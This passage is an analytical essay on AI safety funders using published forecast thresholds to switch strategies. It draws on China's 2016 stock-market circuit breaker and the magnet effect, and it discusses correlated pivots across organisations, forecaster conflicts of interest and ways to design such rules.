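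Even if each organization is indivisible, the AI safety field can still have a mixed portfolio. Suppose ten organizations set their thresholds for switching on at 45%, 48%, 51% and so on up to 72%. When the forecast rises from 50% to 60%, four of them pivot and the other six don't change. The field therefore responds gradually, as long as its members don't all choose the same threshold. Physicists describe the magnetization of iron in a similar way, as the combined effect of many small switches with different thresholds.

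### When people react to the rule

People who know that a threshold is near may act early, whereas a room doesn't cool faster because the furnace is about to start. Many stock exchanges, for example, have *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading after a large price change. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, and their selling can cause the halt. Financial researchers call this the *magnet effect*.

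China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. If its main index, the CSI 300, rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% change ended trading for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on January 4, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. After the pause, the loss reached 7% in less than seven minutes. On January 7, the loss reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

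Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in second-by-second prices of stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. As the index fell toward a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further price decreases didn't, and ordinary volatility didn't rise. In a comparison period without circuit breakers, the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt, but its distance from where the limit would have been had no significant effect on jumps. Traders also became more eager to trade immediately as a halt approached, but offers to trade with them didn't increase.

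Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also concluded that the rule failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. However, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits. This doesn't directly contradict Jian and colleagues' result, because the effect could occur as the market approaches the first limit but not between the two.

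Investors had another reason to sell that week. After a crash in 2015, regulators had banned shareholders with more than 5% of a company from selling for six months. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) notes that the ban was due to expire on January 8, and that some analysts expected these shareholders to sell over 1 trillion yuan of shares. Other investors would have wanted to sell before them. The expiring ban could explain much of the fall, but it explains less well why jumps became more likely near the limits. The circuit breaker probably made the fall more abrupt, but two days of halts are too little evidence to conclude that it caused the fall.

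A funder's published threshold could produce a similar rush. Suppose a funder will cut grants for long-timeline work when the median forecast is three years away, and the median is now 3.5 years away with a volatility of 12 months. The chance of it reaching three years within the next 12 months is about 87%, because it would get there in six months even if the forecast were never revised. If the threshold were a fixed calendar date, also half a year from the median, the chance would be about 62%. Facing an 87% chance of cuts, staff at a training program could sensibly look for other jobs now, and other grantees might start describing their long-timeline projects as urgent.

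The comparison with traders is limited because selling shares moves the index toward the halt, whereas teachers who resign don't change the forecast or make advanced AI arrive sooner. But the program may collapse before the funder has decided anything, which would in effect move the funder's threshold from three years to 3.5. If the forecast then lengthens, the funder will have no long-timeline program left to support.

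People can also influence some of the signals directly. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a few tasks largely determine where a leading model appears on METR's graph, so a company could improve its model's position by training on similar tasks. Forecasters who work for grantees, or hope for grants, may have a stake in which side of a threshold their median falls on. The draft rule's two forecasters should at least disclose who funds them.

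Sharing a signal creates a further risk even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose ten organizations each have a 10% chance of a needless pivot in the next few years. On average, one of them will pivot needlessly, whether or not they use the same forecast. If their signals are independent, the chance that all ten will do so is one in ten billion. If they all follow one forecaster with the same threshold, that chance is 10%, and a single bad update could end most of the field's long-timeline work. The ten would also compete to hire the same engineers in the same month. As more of them moved, short-timeline work would become less neglected, and the case for the last few to follow would weaken.

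Organizations can reduce this risk by choosing different forecasters and spreading out their thresholds. A funder would do better to publish its rule, move its budget in small steps, and guarantee each existing grantee a final year of funding after any cut. Grantees' staff would then have much less reason to leave early, just as bank customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money when the government insures their deposits. Keeping the threshold secret instead would stop grantees from planning and leave nobody able to hold the funder to its rule.
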